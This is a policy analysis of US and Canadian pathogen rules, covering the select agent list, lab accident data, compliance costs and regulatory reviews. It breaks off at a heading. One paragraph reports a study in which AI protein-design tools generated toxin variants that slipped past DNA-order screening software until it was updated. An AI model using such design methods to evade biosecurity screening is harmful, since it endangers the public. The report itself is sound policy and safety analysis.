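On July 1, 2014, federal officials told CDC that staff had found old vials labeled "variola", the smallpox virus, in a storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The room belonged to a Food and Drug Administration laboratory that was preparing to move. The vials seemed to date from the 1950s. By international agreement, only two places may keep smallpox virus, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta and a Russian institute in Siberia. CDC tested the six vials of smallpox and grew live virus from two, but nobody was infected.

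Smallpox virus had been on the list from the start, and the campus belonged to the government's own medical research agency. The rule applied to the vials for years without anyone knowing.

In its 2024 proposal, CDC counted at least 100 reports since 2003 from organizations that had discovered agents they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples belonged to researchers who had left without handing them to a colleague. Some were labeled with outdated pathogen names, and some were in laboratories that had stopped working on them decades before the rules existed.

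The American Society for Microbiology, a professional body, pointed out in comments on the regulations that a laboratory may send an unknown organism away for identification and never hear the result. The laboratory could then unknowingly break the rules by keeping the organism in stock, the society said.

The true number of forgotten samples must be higher than 100, because the count includes only reported finds. People who find an old vial have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting that their institution possessed the agent illegally, while destroying it takes a few minutes in an autoclave. The count is still some guide to the danger, because a sample that everybody has forgotten is unlikely to be stolen and is probably a greater risk to the person who opens the box.

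CDC's remedy, proposed in 2024, is a clearer duty to report. The proposal defined a discovery as finding an agent that the holder did not know was there, and anyone who made one would have to report it, registered or not. The December 2024 rule did not include this. According to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a training company, CDC and APHIS proposed a separate form for discoveries in a Federal Register notice on September 8, 2026. People had been reporting discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases. The public had until November 9 to comment, so the change was still a draft almost three years after the first proposal.

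A reporting duty helps only after somebody finds a forgotten sample. A facility rule could help earlier by requiring laboratories to inventory everything in storage and reassign a scientist's samples when they leave. The select agent rules require detailed inventories, but only of listed agents and only from organizations that know they hold them.

### Live samples labeled as dead

The select agent rules do not apply to dead pathogens, because a dead pathogen cannot infect anyone. This exemption lets scientists develop tests and vaccines from killed bacteria without registering, and lets suppliers send such material by ordinary commercial delivery. But a single laboratory's belief that a sample is dead can remove the sample from every control in the program.

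Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, made this mistake repeatedly for about a decade. It irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent them to other laboratories, mainly to develop and test detection equipment. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of the samples, and the Defense Department disclosed the problem that month. Dugway's samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories, some of them secondhand, in every US state and several other countries. When investigators tested the 33 batches still in stock, 17 contained live spores.

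Nobody fell ill, and the samples held few live spores. In its review, the department blamed weak procedures, including testing too small a portion of each batch. A test on a small sample will often miss a few surviving spores in a large batch. Anthrax spores are hardy, and scientists had no agreed standard for how much radiation would reliably kill them.

Registration did not prevent this. Dugway was a registered laboratory, its staff had passed FBI checks, and anthrax was in Tier 1. Many recipients had none of these safeguards because, according to the paperwork, they were not receiving anthrax. A similar mistake probably caused the Beijing SARS outbreak. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office identified 21 similar cases between 2003 and 2015, of which the program had initially counted only ten.

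The government has since tightened the rules. Laboratories must use an inactivation procedure that they have shown to work, and document it. The 2024 proposal would also define a second test, run on the treated material, to confirm that nothing survived. That test is part of the package CDC postponed.

These measures require evidence that a sample labelled "dead" really is dead. They are probably the right response, since regulating killed samples as if they were live would burden thousands of harmless shipments. But they depend on each laboratory to check its own work, and the recipient usually has to trust the result.

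### Entries that stay too long

Removing an agent can take even longer than adding one. In February 2015, CDC asked for comments on possible changes to the listings of the three *Brucella* species (CDC, 2015). It proposed removing them in January 2016 but left the list unchanged a year later. It asked for comments again in 2020, proposed removal again in January 2024 and removed them in January 2025. The law required a review every two years throughout this period, and the reviews took place, but they did not lead to removal for almost ten years.

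The delay mattered because the three *Brucella* species were the agents most often registered with CDC in 2024. They cause brucellosis in livestock, and many scientists wanted to develop better vaccines and tests. Of 335 comments on the 2020 notice, 286 supported removing *Brucella abortus*, the species found mainly in cattle, so that this research could proceed. APHIS (2024) similarly justified the final rule by saying that removal should allow more organizations to do safe research on these diseases.

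CDC argued for removing *Brucella* from the list because brucellosis rarely kills, responds to antibiotics and almost never passes between people. A few commenters objected that a tiny dose can infect someone and that brucellosis is the most commonly reported infection acquired in clinical laboratories. The Lanzhou leak shows that a disease with a low death rate can do a great deal of harm, but that was a failure of containment. *Brucella* is a real hazard to laboratory workers but would make a weak weapon, so biosafety rules suit it better than a list designed to prevent bioterrorism.

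Removing a pathogen from the list does not end all oversight. The Minnesota Department of Health told laboratories that they no longer had to transfer *Brucella* samples immediately for bioterrorism testing. They still had to report cases and submit samples, because state rules on infectious disease had not changed.

CDC's 2015 notice also covered the bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus, and the Pasteur strain of anthrax, which is weakened. All three were still listed after the 2025 changes. One reason may be that officials are more likely to be blamed for removing an agent than for keeping it. If somebody misuses an agent soon after its removal, people will know who removed it, but few will notice if the burden of registration kept someone from developing a vaccine.

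### Classifying by genetic sequence

Several of these problems arise because the list identifies agents by name. An alternative is to define them by their genes, which the rules already do in part. They cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so someone who built such a virus's genome from purchased DNA would need to register even without holding a natural sample.

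A rule based on gene sequence can be too broad. A 2004 federal law on smallpox covers any derivative of the virus that contains more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. Virologists objected that much milder relatives, including the virus in smallpox vaccine, might meet that test.

The government asked the National Academies, which advise it on science, whether it could base oversight on the dangerous properties a sequence would produce. Their committee concluded in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) that this was not possible and would not be for the foreseeable future. A pathogen's ability to cause disease depends on many genes acting together and on the person it infects, and nobody could reliably predict it from the sequence alone.

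The committee described a more modest system that would only decide whether a new sequence belongs to an agent already on the list. Scientists would collect the genomes of each listed agent and its closest unlisted relatives, then identify the set of genes that distinguishes the agent from those relatives. A synthetic genome with the full set would count as the listed agent, regardless of its name. A second, advisory system would flag individual genes of concern without creating legal duties. Classifying agents by sequence would give scientists and DNA suppliers a clearer line than species names do. It would address modified versions of known threats better than new ones, because it would miss a dangerous organism that resembled nothing on the list. The government has not rebuilt the list this way, and entries are still mostly the names of organisms and toxins.

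Before filling an order, some DNA suppliers run software that compares the requested sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. In the United States this screening has been largely voluntary. It resembles the identity check at the point of sale that the House committee wanted after Reedley, except that it examines the product as well as the customer.

In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI could undermine this check. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to generate more than 70,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins, such as toxins, with altered sequences meant to keep the original structure. They ran these versions through four screening programs, and some of the programs missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the harmful proteins, so the study does not establish how many of the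 designs would work.

The team warned the software's developers before publishing, and some changed their programs. Afterward the programs flagged, on average, about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. These changes took months, far less time than the government has usually taken to change the list. But the fix works only when the supplier screens orders and has installed the update.

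## What do laboratory accident records show?

Counts of laboratory accidents, including minor ones, come from two main sources. The United States and Canada publish yearly totals of the accidents that laboratories must report. Researchers have compiled reports of infections from journals, news stories and government files. Much of the difference between the totals comes from differing definitions of an accident.

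### Accidents that laboratories must report

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. The term "release" covers more than escapes. It includes any occupational exposure to a listed agent, such as a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal, and spills outside a safety cabinet that reach nobody. One of the nine losses was an agent that the laboratory later found, and the other eight were record-keeping errors, such as an inventory that staff had not updated after using up a sample.

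None of the releases made anybody ill. The program agreed with the reporting laboratories that 42 of them carried little or no risk of exposure. The other 231 exposed people, and in 224 of these cases the laboratory arranged medical follow-up, which could include watching for symptoms, blood tests or preventive antibiotics, for a total of 945 people.

Unregistered laboratories, most of which presumably do diagnostic work, sent 190 of the 273 reports. A technician may open a patient's sample at an ordinary bench before a test identifies the tularemia bacterium or another listed agent, and everyone who was close enough then counts as exposed. That would explain why unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people, or between four and five for each report, compared with fewer than two for each exposure at a registered laboratory. The total of 273 therefore largely reflects how often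 listed organisms turn up in routine samples. Registered laboratories, which the program inspects, sent only 83 reports, and the figures imply that 41 of those involved an exposure.

Canada's reporting duty covers far more organisms. Anyone with a federal license to work with human pathogens in Risk Group 2 or above must report an exposure without delay. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) analyzed that year's 102 exposure reports. It excluded 31, mostly because an investigation had ruled out an exposure or the law did not require a report. The remaining 71 confirmed incidents affected 132 people, of whom one had a confirmed infection and two had suspected infections.

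The 71 incidents across 1,052 active licenses amount to 67.5 per 1,000 licenses. The average for 2016 to 2023 was 55.5, but the yearly rate had ranged from 38 to 95, so the difference could be chance. A license is also a crude unit, because it may cover a small team or a large hospital laboratory, and the agency does not know how many people work under each one. Private companies held half of the licenses and reported six incidents, or 11.5 per 1,000, while government public health laboratories reported 262 per 1,000. Companies may do less work with live pathogens, take more care or report less, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

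### Infections in the published record

Most countries have no such system, so worldwide reviews have to rely on published cases. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched a medical literature database, a register of laboratory infections and two other online sources, in English, Chinese and German. They found 94 usable reports describing 309 infections with 51 pathogens. Eight people died. Risk Group 2 organisms caused 81 percent of the infections, and the reviewers attributed 69 percent of the infections to procedural error.

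Procedural error is a broad category here, covering poor training, the wrong protective equipment, failing to wash hands and sniffing a culture plate. The reviewers counted suspected breaches as well as proven ones.

One outbreak also raises both percentages considerably. Salmonella from teaching and clinical microbiology laboratories infected 109 people across 38 US states, including children who lived with someone who worked or studied in them. Without that outbreak, 200 infections remain, and the Risk Group 2 share falls to 71 percent. The share from procedural error falls to a little over half, if the reviewers classified the outbreak the way they classified nearly all their cases of that Salmonella strain.

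The same review separately lists 16 escapes, 12 of which got past the laboratory's outer barrier. The others include the forgotten smallpox vials at NIH, which infected nobody, so "escape" is also a loose term.

A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted 712 infections in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024, more than double the earlier total. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories for 227 infections and five deaths. The two teams shared members, and three extra years are unlikely to explain the whole increase. The number of known infections probably depends a good deal on how hard people look for them. The later team also judged that most causes were unknown or under-reported, which is a reason to treat the earlier 69 percent with caution.

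*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that someone could use as a weapon or that need similar safeguards. It leaves out ordinary infections in clinical laboratories but includes deliberate acts such as the 2001 anthrax letters. Manheim and Lewis did not search systematically, but drew on earlier lists, press articles, and US government and university files that campaigners had obtained through public-records requests.

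### What goes unreported

Workers may keep quiet about an accident because they expect blame, laboratories because they fear losing funding, and governments because they want to avoid embarrassment. Manheim and Lewis found only three of their 71 events in a review of published medical papers. That review covered only American workplaces over ten years, but the gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation. More than half of the infections in the 2023 review likewise came from nine online reports, not from journals.

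The best evidence on how many laboratory infections never become public comes from Belgium. Manheim and Lewis describe an anonymous survey there, covering 2007 to 2012, that found 74 to 95 infections nobody had made public. Between 19 and 26 of them involved organisms in the Belgian equivalent of Risk Group 3, including those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. Only three Belgian infections were already public, and none involved organisms in that group. If these figures cover comparable periods, 3 or 4 percent of the infections were public.

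Underreporting also distorts the mix of cases. Eight of the 309 infections were fatal, but that rate of 2.6 percent probably overstates how often laboratory infections kill, because journals rarely report mild cases of food poisoning, for example. Some infections are missing because nobody traced them to the laboratory. If a technician catches tuberculosis in a city where the disease is common, the source could be the laboratory or the community.

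Better reporting can make safety appear to get worse. The Canadian agency ran webinars, courses and inspections to encourage reports, and the median delay between an accident and its report fell from 16 days in 2016 to five in 2024. Tran and colleagues think better reporting may account for part of the recent rise in reported incidents.

### How often an accident leads to infection

A record with no illnesses still sets an upper limit on the risk. If every release had the same chance, p, of making someone ill, independently of the others, the chance of no illness in 273 releases would be (1 − p)^273. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1.1 percent, so if the true risk were higher than that, a year like 2024 would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of releases is a common shortcut that gives the same answer.

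Neither assumption is quite right. A needlestick with Ebola virus is far more dangerous than a few minutes near a culture plate, and an upper bound on the average risk does not limit the risk from the worst exposures. One mishandled sample can also lead to several related reports.

The longer American record suggests that the true infection rate is not far below the limit. Manheim and Lewis estimate that about 1 percent of reported possible releases led to an infection in the years before their study. At that rate, there would be about a 6 percent chance of no infections in a year with 273 releases. Perhaps 2024 was a lucky year, or the rate has fallen. The 2024 report also refers to illness, which may matter because some of the earlier infections caused no symptoms and laboratories found them only through blood tests.

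Canada recorded three suspected or confirmed infections in 71 incidents, a rate of 4.2 percent. With so few cases, the plausible range is about 1 to 12 percent. The Canadian figures from 2016 to 2024 total 507 incidents and 33 suspected or confirmed infections. The table compares these rates with the American ones and gives the 95 percent limit where there were no illnesses.

| Basis | Incidents | Infections or illnesses | Rate |
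|---|---|---|---|
| US, all releases, 2024 | 273 | 0 | Below 1.1% |
| US, releases that exposed someone, 2024 | 231 | 0 | Below 1.3% |
| US, exposures at registered laboratories, 2024 | 41 | 0 | Below 7.0% |
| Canada, 2024 | 71 | 3 | 4.2% |
| Canada, 2016–2024 | 507 | 33 | 6.5% |
| Canada, confirmed infections only, 2016–2024 | 507 | 14 | 2.8% |

These rates do not show that American laboratories are safer. The American figure covers a short list of agents, while the Canadian one includes common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, which caused the one confirmed infection in 2024. The denominators also differ, and so do the rules for counting incidents. Canada drops a report once an investigation has ruled out exposure, but an American release stays in the total even if it exposed nobody.

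The difference in reporting duties matters even more. An American hospital that exposes its staff to a listed agent in a patient's sample must report it, even if the hospital is not registered. Canadian law does not require reports about uncultured samples or from facilities exempt from licensing. The Public Health Agency of Canada has received 213 voluntary reports of incidents outside the legal duty, according to its *Voluntary Incident Reporting*, and these are not in the 71. A large share of the American total therefore comes from a kind of laboratory work that the Canadian total partly leaves out. Preventive antibiotics may also have stopped some American exposures from causing illness.

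The comparison with registered American laboratories alone is closer but inconclusive. If their true rate of illness per exposure were Canada's 4.2 percent, 41 exposures would still produce no illnesses about one time in six.

### Infections from unlisted organisms

Most recorded infections involve organisms that no security list covers. Of the 309 infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review, about 42, or 14 percent, involved organisms on the US list as it stood in 2024. Excluding the large Salmonella outbreak raises the share to 21 percent. These figures are approximate, partly because 12 reports of *Brucella* infection did not name the species. *Brucella* accounted for 27 of the 42 infections, and the US removed its three listed species in January 2025. On the current list, the total would be about 15 infections, or 5 percent.

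The Canadian data are similar. Biological agents on Canada's security list made up 24 percent of those in the 2024 incidents. From 2016 to 2024, 61 percent of the pathogens belonged to Risk Group 2, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Most Common Pathogens in Exposure Incidents*. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) examined nine infections, six of which came from *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. A government that relied on a list alone would miss most of the harm that laboratories ordinarily do to their staff.

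This does not show that work with common organisms is more dangerous. In Canada, 93 percent of licenses are for Risk Group 2, so one would expect most accidents to happen there. Nor does it show that the list fails at its purpose, which is to prevent misuse. The list does single out organisms with worse consequences. Plague and Ebola caused three of the eight deaths in the 2023 review, and 13 of the 16 escapes involved organisms on the 2024 list. The escape figure may be inflated, because a mishap with anthrax or smallpox is more likely to become public than one with Salmonella.

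The Canadian incidents also show a weakness in lists, even for the organisms they name. Listed agents turned up 18 times in the 2024 incidents, although only four of the 1,052 licenses were specifically for such agents. Tran and colleagues found that staff had often handled a culture on an open bench without knowing that it contained a higher-risk organism. Most American releases seem to happen in a similar way. An artifact rule can require precautions only after somebody has identified the organism, and by then the exposure has happened. Biosafety levels can protect people earlier by setting rules for every unidentified culture, such as opening it only in a safety cabinet. The agency's analysts recommend more emphasis on cabinets.

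### Very large escapes

Counts of ordinary infections are almost useless for estimating the chance of a disaster. Blacksell and colleagues put the Lanzhou leak at 10,528 cases, the city health commission's total at the end of November 2020, which is 34 times the 309 laboratory infections in their review. A regulator who had studied only those 309 would have had no reason to expect an outbreak that large.

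The largest event on Manheim and Lewis's list is the influenza epidemic of 1977. A strain that had last circulated around 1950 reappeared and infected millions of people, mostly the young, because older people had some immunity. Researchers are nearly certain that human action reintroduced it, but they disagree about whether it came from a vaccine trial, a laboratory or a weapons program. In 2004 and 2005, a company that made test kits mistakenly sent the 1957 pandemic strain to more than 6,000 laboratories around the world, and nobody is known to have caught it. Neither strain is on the US health department's pathogen list, so an influenza escape could be very large and still fall outside the artifact rule.

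The long American record without a community outbreak offers limited reassurance. The Federal Select Agent Program reports no illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. If each of the 22 years carried the same independent risk of an outbreak, the calculation used above puts the upper limit on that risk at about 13 percent a year. The true risk could be a thousand times smaller, but 22 years without an outbreak are too few to show that. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe have to come from models of how a pathogen would spread, which involve a lot of guesswork. Manheim and Lewis quote one estimate that an escaped bird-flu-like virus would have perhaps a 15 percent chance of starting a pandemic.

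### Testing the effect of the rules

No study has isolated the effect of either kind of rule on accident rates. *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents* (El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues, 2022), a Canadian study, used a statistical model of monthly exposure incidents to test the effects of season, sector, cause and staff experience. All the laboratories were under the same law, so the model could not estimate the law's effect.

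The closest thing to a test of containment is *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026). It analyzed 1,126 incidents, of which 148 led to outbreaks of five or more cases and 81 were fatal. In its regression models, incidents in higher-containment laboratories were less likely to end badly. This is only modest evidence for biosafety levels, because CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* reports that the level mattered little compared with other factors, and that the cause of the incident mattered most. Where somebody had failed to inactivate a pathogen fully, as at Dugway, the odds of an outbreak were about 100 times those for the baseline cause.

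The study's design also limits what it can show about facility rules. It includes only incidents that happened, so it can show whether containment keeps an accident small but not whether containment prevents accidents. It compares laboratories by the measures they used, whether or not a law required them, so a laboratory that adopted BSL-3 voluntarily would count the same as one under a permit like Boston's.

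A fair test of a rule would compare similar laboratories with and without it, or the same laboratories before and after it changed. The US removed three *Brucella* species from its list, which allows a before-and-after comparison. These species accounted for 240 of the 1,391 identifications of listed agents that laboratories reported to CDC in 2024, so reported releases will probably fall even if nobody works more safely. Delisting also ended the federal duty to report *Brucella* exposures, which removes the most obvious data. But states such as Minnesota still require reports of brucellosis cases, so researchers could check whether more laboratory workers catch the disease now that their employers no longer have to register.

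## What does compliance cost, and who pays?

Laboratories spend money and staff time complying with biological rules. The rules also delay their work and lead them to forgo some research. There are some figures for money and staff time, fewer for delay, and hardly any for forgone research. Most concern the select agent program, and many are more than ten years old.

### Money and staff time

Federal agencies must estimate how long their paperwork takes to complete. CDC's *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2023) estimates that the select agent rules require 3,539 hours of paperwork a year nationwide. CDC allowed each registered organization one hour a year for its security plan and one for its biosafety plan, allowed each new applicant five hours to apply, and stated that respondents would bear no cost.

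CDC's estimate of national compliance hours was almost certainly too low. In a 2006 survey by the Stimson Center, a think tank, researchers reported spending about four hours a week on select agent compliance. At that rate, 18 researchers working 50 weeks a year would account for CDC's national total. Learn Laws reports that the government's September 2026 notice raised the estimate to 8,919 hours, partly to correct earlier underestimates. That is still less than 40 hours a year for each registered organization.

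Much of the paperwork comes after registration. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments to registrations in 2024, or about four per organization. More than half, 551, changed the description of already approved research. Another 126 added a new line of research, and 47 modified a room.

Security and equipment cost far more than paperwork. The main source on these costs is the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). Its committee did not collect detailed cost data itself, so it relied on figures from government and institutions.

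| Cost | Amount | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | $1 million to $4 million | Public comments on the rules |
| Running for a year | $100,000 to $700,000 | Public comments on the rules |
| Complying for a year, per facility | $15,300 to $170,000 | Government analysis, 2005 |
| Complying for a year, all facilities | $16 million | Government analysis, 2005 |
| Security upgrades at one federal animal disease laboratory | More than $550,000 | Agriculture Department |

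The institutions' cost estimates are several times the government's. Institutions that comment on a rule have a reason to give high estimates, and the agency proposing it has a reason to give low ones. They may also have counted different things. A laboratory that grows plague bacteria needs filters and safety cabinets whether or not the bacterium is on a list, so a fair estimate of the list's cost would leave those out.

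Some of the spending adds little security. The program's standards for physical security were so vague that designers often built more than a site needed, according to the National Research Council. The Southwest Foundation for Biomedical Research, which ran a BSL-4 laboratory in Texas, estimated that inspections by various agencies took nearly a quarter of the laboratory's time and resources. Government auditors criticized one of the laboratory's windows as a security risk, although it had bars and bulletproof glass and other maximum-containment laboratories had recommended its position.

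Counting vials is another example. A thief could take an invisible amount of bacteria from a tube, grow more elsewhere and leave the count unchanged. The committee recommended recording which agents a laboratory holds, where they are and who can reach them, and dropping the counts except when material moves between sites. A 2015 review by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, heard from 118 stakeholders and likewise recommended keeping inventories without asking laboratories to measure quantities of living agents. Dropping these measurements would cut costs without making theft any easier.

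### Who pays

Public money from several budgets covers much of the cost. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, paid for a network of high-containment laboratories. It also paid nearly all the running costs of a center at Harvard Medical School, so scientists there used the BSL-3 laboratory for free. Elsewhere, laboratories charge each project a fee, or the university pays from its overheads, the share of each grant meant for buildings and administration. The National Research Council found that security and safety costs far exceeded the money from overheads.

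When neither source is enough, research funds cover the difference. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used such funds for required security upgrades (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*).

The National Research Council wanted federal funders to pay for security separately from research, as they do for research ships. For a $1 million project that needs 30 days at sea, the scientist applies for the $1 million and the ship's operator applies for the $750,000 it costs to run the ship at $25,000 a day. Security costs would then no longer compete with experiments for the same grant. Six years later, the National Science and Technology Council still listed how to fund security as a question for further analysis.

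### Delay

New laboratories can wait years for approval. At the start of 2024, the program had 12 unfinished applications, two from 2019, four from 2022 and six from 2023. During the year it approved six, and two applicants withdrew, one of whom had applied in 2019. The other four were still waiting at the end of December. The program did not publish the reasons for the delays, and the applicants may have caused some of them, since a laboratory still under construction cannot pass an inspection.

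New staff also wait longer to enter laboratories. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, needed about a month to get into its BSL-4 laboratory in 1998. By 2010, newcomers needed six to nine months to enter a BSL-3 laboratory for training, she told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The Army adds its own requirements to the federal ones, so the select agent rules explain only part of that wait. Hensley, who called the rules "the price of doing business", had also spent nine months trying to get a German institute's sample of the virus that killed an American soldier.

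Some delays come from repeating work. The 2015 review recommended letting a person cleared at one registered institution move to another without waiting for a new security check. It also called for quicker inspection reports and faster approvals in an emergency. Inspection reports, at least, no longer take long. The average final report took 19 days in 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary*, even though a lapse in funding disrupted the program that autumn.

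Delay is hard to price, but it matters most to people early in their careers, who need publications to win grants and promotions. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, add that many institutions have cut the number of staff and visiting scientists in their select agent programs to save on vetting. These cuts leave fewer places for researchers to train.

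### Does listing discourage research?

The most serious complaint is that the list slows work on vaccines and treatments for the listed diseases. Casadevall and Relman, two microbiologists, argued that the rules might therefore leave society more vulnerable to both attacks and natural epidemics. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes an Arizona scientist whose research on valley fever, a lung disease that strikes 50,000 people a year, stopped because of the clearance process. The fungus that causes it is no longer on the list.

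Dias and colleagues tried to measure the effect in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002, leaving out those the rules would not affect, such as review articles. They divided the counts by the research funding recorded in two databases. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list.

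| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the comparison organism also became more expensive. If anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have followed the same trend, anthrax research ended up costing about 3.7 times as much as it would have, and Ebola research about 1.5 times as much.

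We cannot attribute all of the extra increase to the rules. Morse, a CDC scientist who helped design the original list, objects that the study did not consider the kind of research being funded. Animal experiments at BSL-3 and BSL-4 are expensive, and the price of laboratory animals had risen. Universities were also making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants, although that should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. Morse has an interest in defending the program, but the objection about animal experiments is good because the comparison does not correct for them.

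The surge in funding after the 2001 attacks could have had a similar effect. Papers appear years after the grants that pay for them, and a field that suddenly gets much more money may spend a lot of it on equipment and new staff. This might help explain why the cost rose so much more for anthrax than for Ebola, even though the same rules covered both. Or the new rules may have changed less for Ebola work because it already took place under the strictest containment.

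Most of the study's other results suggest that listing did not drive scientists away. The number of papers per year on the two listed organisms rose markedly after 2002, and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. Research spread to more institutions. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola, and the decline was in work without live, virulent bacteria, the kind of work the rules affect least. In interviews, scientists said that restrictions on transfers and laboratory access slowed collaboration, but most saw more collaboration than before.

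Researchers' own opinions are similarly mixed. Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist, told Grant that it was becoming "grossly impossible to do meaningful research". Yet in a survey of leading researchers at federally funded biodefense centers, 93 percent agreed that the government should regulate select agents. Many of them worried about accidentally breaking a rule.

On this evidence, listing probably makes research slower and more expensive, but it did not reduce the amount of anthrax and Ebola research while federal money was plentiful. That finding may not hold for less prominent diseases, which received no comparable funding. Paper counts also do not measure how many vaccines or treatments the rules delayed. Comparing vaccine work on *Brucella* before and after its delisting would be a better test.

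Institutions that left the program are harder to study. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organizations withdrew their registrations. The program gave a reason only for the three that left in 2024, saying they no longer needed to hold or work with listed agents. That could describe a laboratory that had finished its project or one that had decided the work was not worth the expense. Some of the people Berger and colleagues spoke to said that security costs and growing paperwork had contributed to decisions to stop. The team warned that it had spoken to too few people to say how common this was, and that little or no quantitative data existed on such indirect effects.

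### The cost of containment

A BSL-3 laboratory is expensive even where no law requires a permit. The institute that funded the high-containment network put tens to hundreds of millions of dollars into each of two national and 13 regional laboratories. George Mason University in Virginia expected its new research building, with BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories, to cost two and a half to three times as much to run as its other laboratories. The costs included air handling, maintenance, and security for the select agents the building would hold. The university planned 13 guards for the building, which would have fewer than 70 staff, while five guards covered the rest of a campus with more than 4,000 students.

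The main cost of a biosafety committee is staff time. A committee with the minimum of five members that met for two hours a month would spend 120 staff hours a year in meetings, not counting the time needed to read applications and write up decisions. Berger and colleagues point out that time spent on projects that turn out to be exempt is also a cost.

These costs are largely fixed, so they are harder on small institutions. A committee, a biosafety officer and a set of plans cost nearly as much for two projects as for twenty. If complying with the select agent rules costs $100,000 a year, that is $20,000 per scientist in a group of five and $1,000 in a group of 100. A small institution can send its scientists to a larger laboratory instead, but the host must vet them, and visiting programs have shrunk for that reason. The 2015 review also raised the possibility of relaxing some security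 rules for laboratories that keep a listed agent only to check that their diagnostic tests work.

### A few holders or every laboratory

An artifact rule such as the select agent list puts a heavy burden on a few known holders. If the government's 2005 estimate of $16 million a year was right, and about 300 organizations were registered, the average cost was about $53,000 each. Everyone else pays almost nothing, except laboratories that must report finding a listed agent in a patient's sample.

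A facility rule spreads a lighter burden over everyone who works at the covered level. A laboratory that already follows the BMBL and has a biosafety committee would mainly have to add a permit application and an inspection. The largest new costs would fall on privately funded laboratories that do neither. Even if a permit cost each laboratory only a tenth as much as select agent registration, the national total would be higher if the rule covered more than ten times as many laboratories. Without a full count of BSL-3 laboratories, nobody can tell whether it would.

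The two kinds of rule also give people different ways to avoid the burden. Under a list rule, a scientist who finds registration too burdensome can switch to an unlisted organism, so some research on listed diseases never happens. Berger and colleagues report that delays may push researchers toward unregulated work. Under a facility rule, the easiest way to avoid the burden is to judge that an experiment needs only BSL-2. If that level is too low, the research goes ahead with less protection than it needs.

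## Has any country replaced one kind of rule with the other?

The United States considered dropping its pathogen list in 2016 but kept it. Canada, which licenses nearly everyone who works with organisms that cause human disease, still keeps a short list of the most dangerous ones. The nearest thing to a replacement is a US funding policy from July 2026, whose rules depend on the kind of experiment rather than the laboratory or the pathogen.

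### The American review of 2016

In February 2016 a federal committee called FTAC-Bio began asking universities, professional societies and government officials whether the government should regulate biosafety at every institution that uses hazardous organisms, or at least at those working at BSL-3 and above. It also asked whether the government could manage the risks without naming particular pathogens. The committee was part of the National Science and Technology Council, whose 2015 review of the select agent rules had left both questions open. Many of its members came from agencies that run the existing system, including CDC, the Agriculture Department and the FBI.

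On the first question, the committee's options did not include a federal license for laboratories. One option was for NIH to require institutional biosafety committees to review all hazardous work, not just genetic engineering. More than four-fifths of the committees registered with NIH already had a wider role, so for most institutions this would have made an existing practice mandatory. Another option was for outside bodies to accredit biosafety programs, as they already did for research on animals and human volunteers, though the expense would be hardest on small institutions.

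The committee gave full support only to a standard on infectious diseases that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, was drafting. The standard would have made the ideas in the BMBL binding on covered employers whether or not they took federal money. It would not have applied to public universities in many states, because federal workplace law does not cover state employees.

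NIH took up the idea of wider committees nine years after the report. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing its genetic engineering guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, including natural pathogens that cause human disease. According to NIH's table of changes (2026), each institution would need an NIH-approved assurance, renewed every four years. It would report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4 to NIH and post all its incident reports online. Low-risk work would get lighter review. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The policy would still apply only to institutions that receive NIH funding, so it would not cover a laboratory like the one in Reedley.

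### Why the committee kept the list

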